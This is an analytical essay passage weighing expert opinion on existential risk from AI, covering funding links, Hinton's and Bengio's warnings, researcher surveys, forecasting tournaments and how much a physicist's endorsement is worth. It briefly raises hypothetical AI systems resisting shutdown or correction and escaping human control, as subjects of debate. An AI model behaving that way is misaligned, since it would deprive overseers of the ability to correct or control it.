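In an April 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that wealthy supporters of seven overlapping movements pay for both the race to build AGI and the campaign against its dangers. The movements include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics.

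The claim about money is largely accurate. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, the same year he paid for FLI's grants. Tallinn co-founded CSER and FLI, and led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy, which added to FLI's first grants, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

The claim about ideology fits some of the physicists better than others. Tegmark's hope that life will spread through the cosmos is close to what Gebru and Torres describe, but Rees's worries about power grids are unrelated to that ideology. FLI now wants to prohibit superintelligence, so it is hard to see the organization as part of the race to build it. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose that people can test, and Aguirre's "tool AI" is similar. The history of a movement is also not evidence of whether a machine would resist being switched off.

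### What a physicist may know

Physicists have experience estimating the risk of things that have never happened, such as a bomb igniting the atmosphere. They check one another's estimates, as Kent did with Tegmark and Bostrom's. This experience helps less with AI, because nobody has a theory of AI as good as the nuclear physics of 1946.

Physics can also be good training for AI research. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues mostly at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power to train it. The error is roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power, so ten times as much cuts the error by about 11 per cent. This let companies predict how far a larger model's error would fall before they paid to train it. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic. His knowledge of AI comes from working on it, and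 his physics degree alone wouldn't have provided it.

Tegmark, too, had published almost nothing on machine learning when he co-founded FLI in 2014. Since then he has co-written papers on why neural networks learn so well, how to extract programs from them and how reliably AI can write verified software. Brooks's remark, which was not about Tegmark, would be wrong if applied to him now. But most of the networks he has reverse-engineered are tiny, and he hasn't trained a leading commercial model.

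Academics also have less to lose than company employees if AI development slows down. The public seems to value this a little. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers came first, with 50 per cent expressing at least a fair amount of confidence, just ahead of the US military at 49 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about physicists, or about whose warnings people would believe. FLI's founders aren't fully independent, since Tallinn has invested in one of the companies they criticise.

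### Hinton and Bengio change sides

Until 2023, critics could dismiss the warnings as coming from outsiders, though Russell, an AI researcher, was an exception. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Bengio signed FLI's letter calling for a pause in March 2023. In May, Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so.

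Hinton also gave a reason that others could examine. Thousands of copies of one neural network can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. Engineers already train large models this way. Because people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through speech and writing, Hinton concluded that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, which is a more speculative claim.

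After that, critics could no longer say that the people who worried didn't work in AI, and some began to question their motives instead. In October 2023 Ng said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

Hinton's and Bengio's reputations can't settle the matter, because LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the risk is far lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio's as 20 per cent and LeCun's as below 0.01 per cent. The three may not all have meant the same catastrophe, but even Hinton's lowest figure is at least a thousand times LeCun's.

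### What surveys of researchers found

Some experts were worried before Hawking began his warnings. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave about a one in three chance that AI as capable as people would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, so they may have taken the idea more seriously than most researchers.

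Three larger or more recent studies allow a better comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked an open question instead of asking for probabilities. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked its expert panel about mass death, a broader category than extinction.

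| Study | When | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| The same | October 2023 | The chance of the same outcome because people can't control advanced AI | Median 10% |
| The same | October 2023 | The chance of the same outcome within 100 years | Median 5% |
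| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | The chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different people. Of those asked the first, 47 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent of those asked the second. Since people like round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a measurement.

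The same survey gives another reason for caution. Respondents' combined answers to two separate questions gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so these dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

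About 15 per cent of those invited answered the survey, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to do so. The AI researcher Thomas Dietterich, who had received one of FLI's first grants, declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it. The median was still 5 per cent among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

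That last fact is good evidence against bias, but it also makes the 5 per cent less impressive as an expert judgement. People who have hardly thought about a question aren't experts on it, even if they publish at the best conferences. Bias can be large in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard that had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the average answer beforehand was 50.5 per cent.

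O'Donovan and colleagues take their 3 per cent as evidence that existential risk gets disproportionate attention. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all worried more people, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. But someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction might still worry most about fraud, which is already happening, so the two surveys' findings can both be right. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a weaker sample, since they analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 per cent.

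AI researchers partly agree with Ng and Brooks. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 54 per cent rated the problem Russell described, that an advanced AI may give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, as very important or among the most important in the field. Respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems, which is close to what Ng had said about Mars.

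Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI. Of these, 63 per cent either had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (the usual term for the tendencies Omohundro described) or knew only the name. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas, while safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The survey doesn't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek them out, and only a tenth of those invited answered it.

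### Four months of argument

If the disagreement came from ignorance, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 tournament by having subject experts and superforecasters exchange arguments for four months and paying them for persuasive ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

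Some of the gap may come from who took part. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The question format may also matter. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Nobody had tested whether experts or superforecasters would do the same.

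The experts' predictions of AI progress later proved more accurate than the superforecasters'. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had put the chance of this at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants who were more accurate on the questions resolved so far did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy about short-term AI progress is therefore not yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

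By spring 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Physicists who disagree

Rees doubts that machines will take over soon, and Roger Penrose thinks no computer can reproduce human understanding. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the warnings for a different reason. He accepts that AGI is possible but argues that it would be a person, able to understand exactly what we can. On this view, a superintelligence might think faster than we do but couldn't be beyond our comprehension, and we should raise such minds as members of society rather than restrain them. The argument is not very reassuring, because a person who thought a million times faster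 than everyone else could be dangerous even if others could eventually follow all of their ideas.

In a November 2023 podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll argued that language models don't represent the world as people do, and that words such as "intelligence" and "values" mislead us about them. He had asked GPT-4 about chess on a board whose opposite edges are joined, and it hadn't noticed that the two kings would start next to each other. But the same year, Tegmark's group found a map of the world inside a language model, which suggests that such a model represents at least some of the world. A model could have that map and still miss the problem with the kings, so neither example settles the question.

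The string theorist Michio Kaku told CNN in August 2023 that chatbots were "glorified" tape recorders that splice together pieces of what people have put on the web. That now looks wrong, because AI has since proved conjectures that had no proof on the web to copy. Kaku was as much an outsider to AI as Hawking, and his fame did not make his scepticism more reliable.

### What an endorsement is worth

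In 2015 a Scientific American columnist wrote that it was one thing for an easily spooked public to mistrust AI, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" He then said that all three were responding to an initiative by Tegmark. If so, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it would have been had they reached the same conclusion separately.

Suppose a reader gives the argument for AI risk a 10 per cent chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a famous physicist who considers the argument would endorse it 60 per cent of the time if it is sound and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. One endorsement then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and raises the chance to about 14 per cent. Four independent endorsements would raise it to 36 per cent. But Hawking wrote with Tegmark, Tegmark and Aguirre founded two institutes together, and Tallinn worked with both Rees and Tegmark,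 so their endorsements are much weaker evidence than independent ones would be. Newspapers also seldom report on physicists who read the argument and were unconcerned.

The endorsement carries more weight on some points than others. When Hawking said that no physical law prevents a machine from outperforming a brain, he was speaking about his own subject, and most of his critics in AI agreed with him. Tegmark's published work gives him credibility on how to extract a program from a small network. Neither man's expertise in physics extends to whether a future AI will resist correction, how soon anyone will build one, or whether China and the United States could agree not to. On those questions, a physicist's estimate of extinction risk deserves very little weight unless the physicist explains where the number came from.

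An expert's judgement is most useful when nobody else can follow the reasoning, as with a difficult measurement. Most of the argument about AI risk can be followed by non-experts. A reader can understand the paperclip example in ten minutes without any physics, and can then ask whether real AI systems pursue fixed goals as it assumes. Hawking's endorsement is a fair reason to examine the argument, but it adds almost nothing once the reader has done so.
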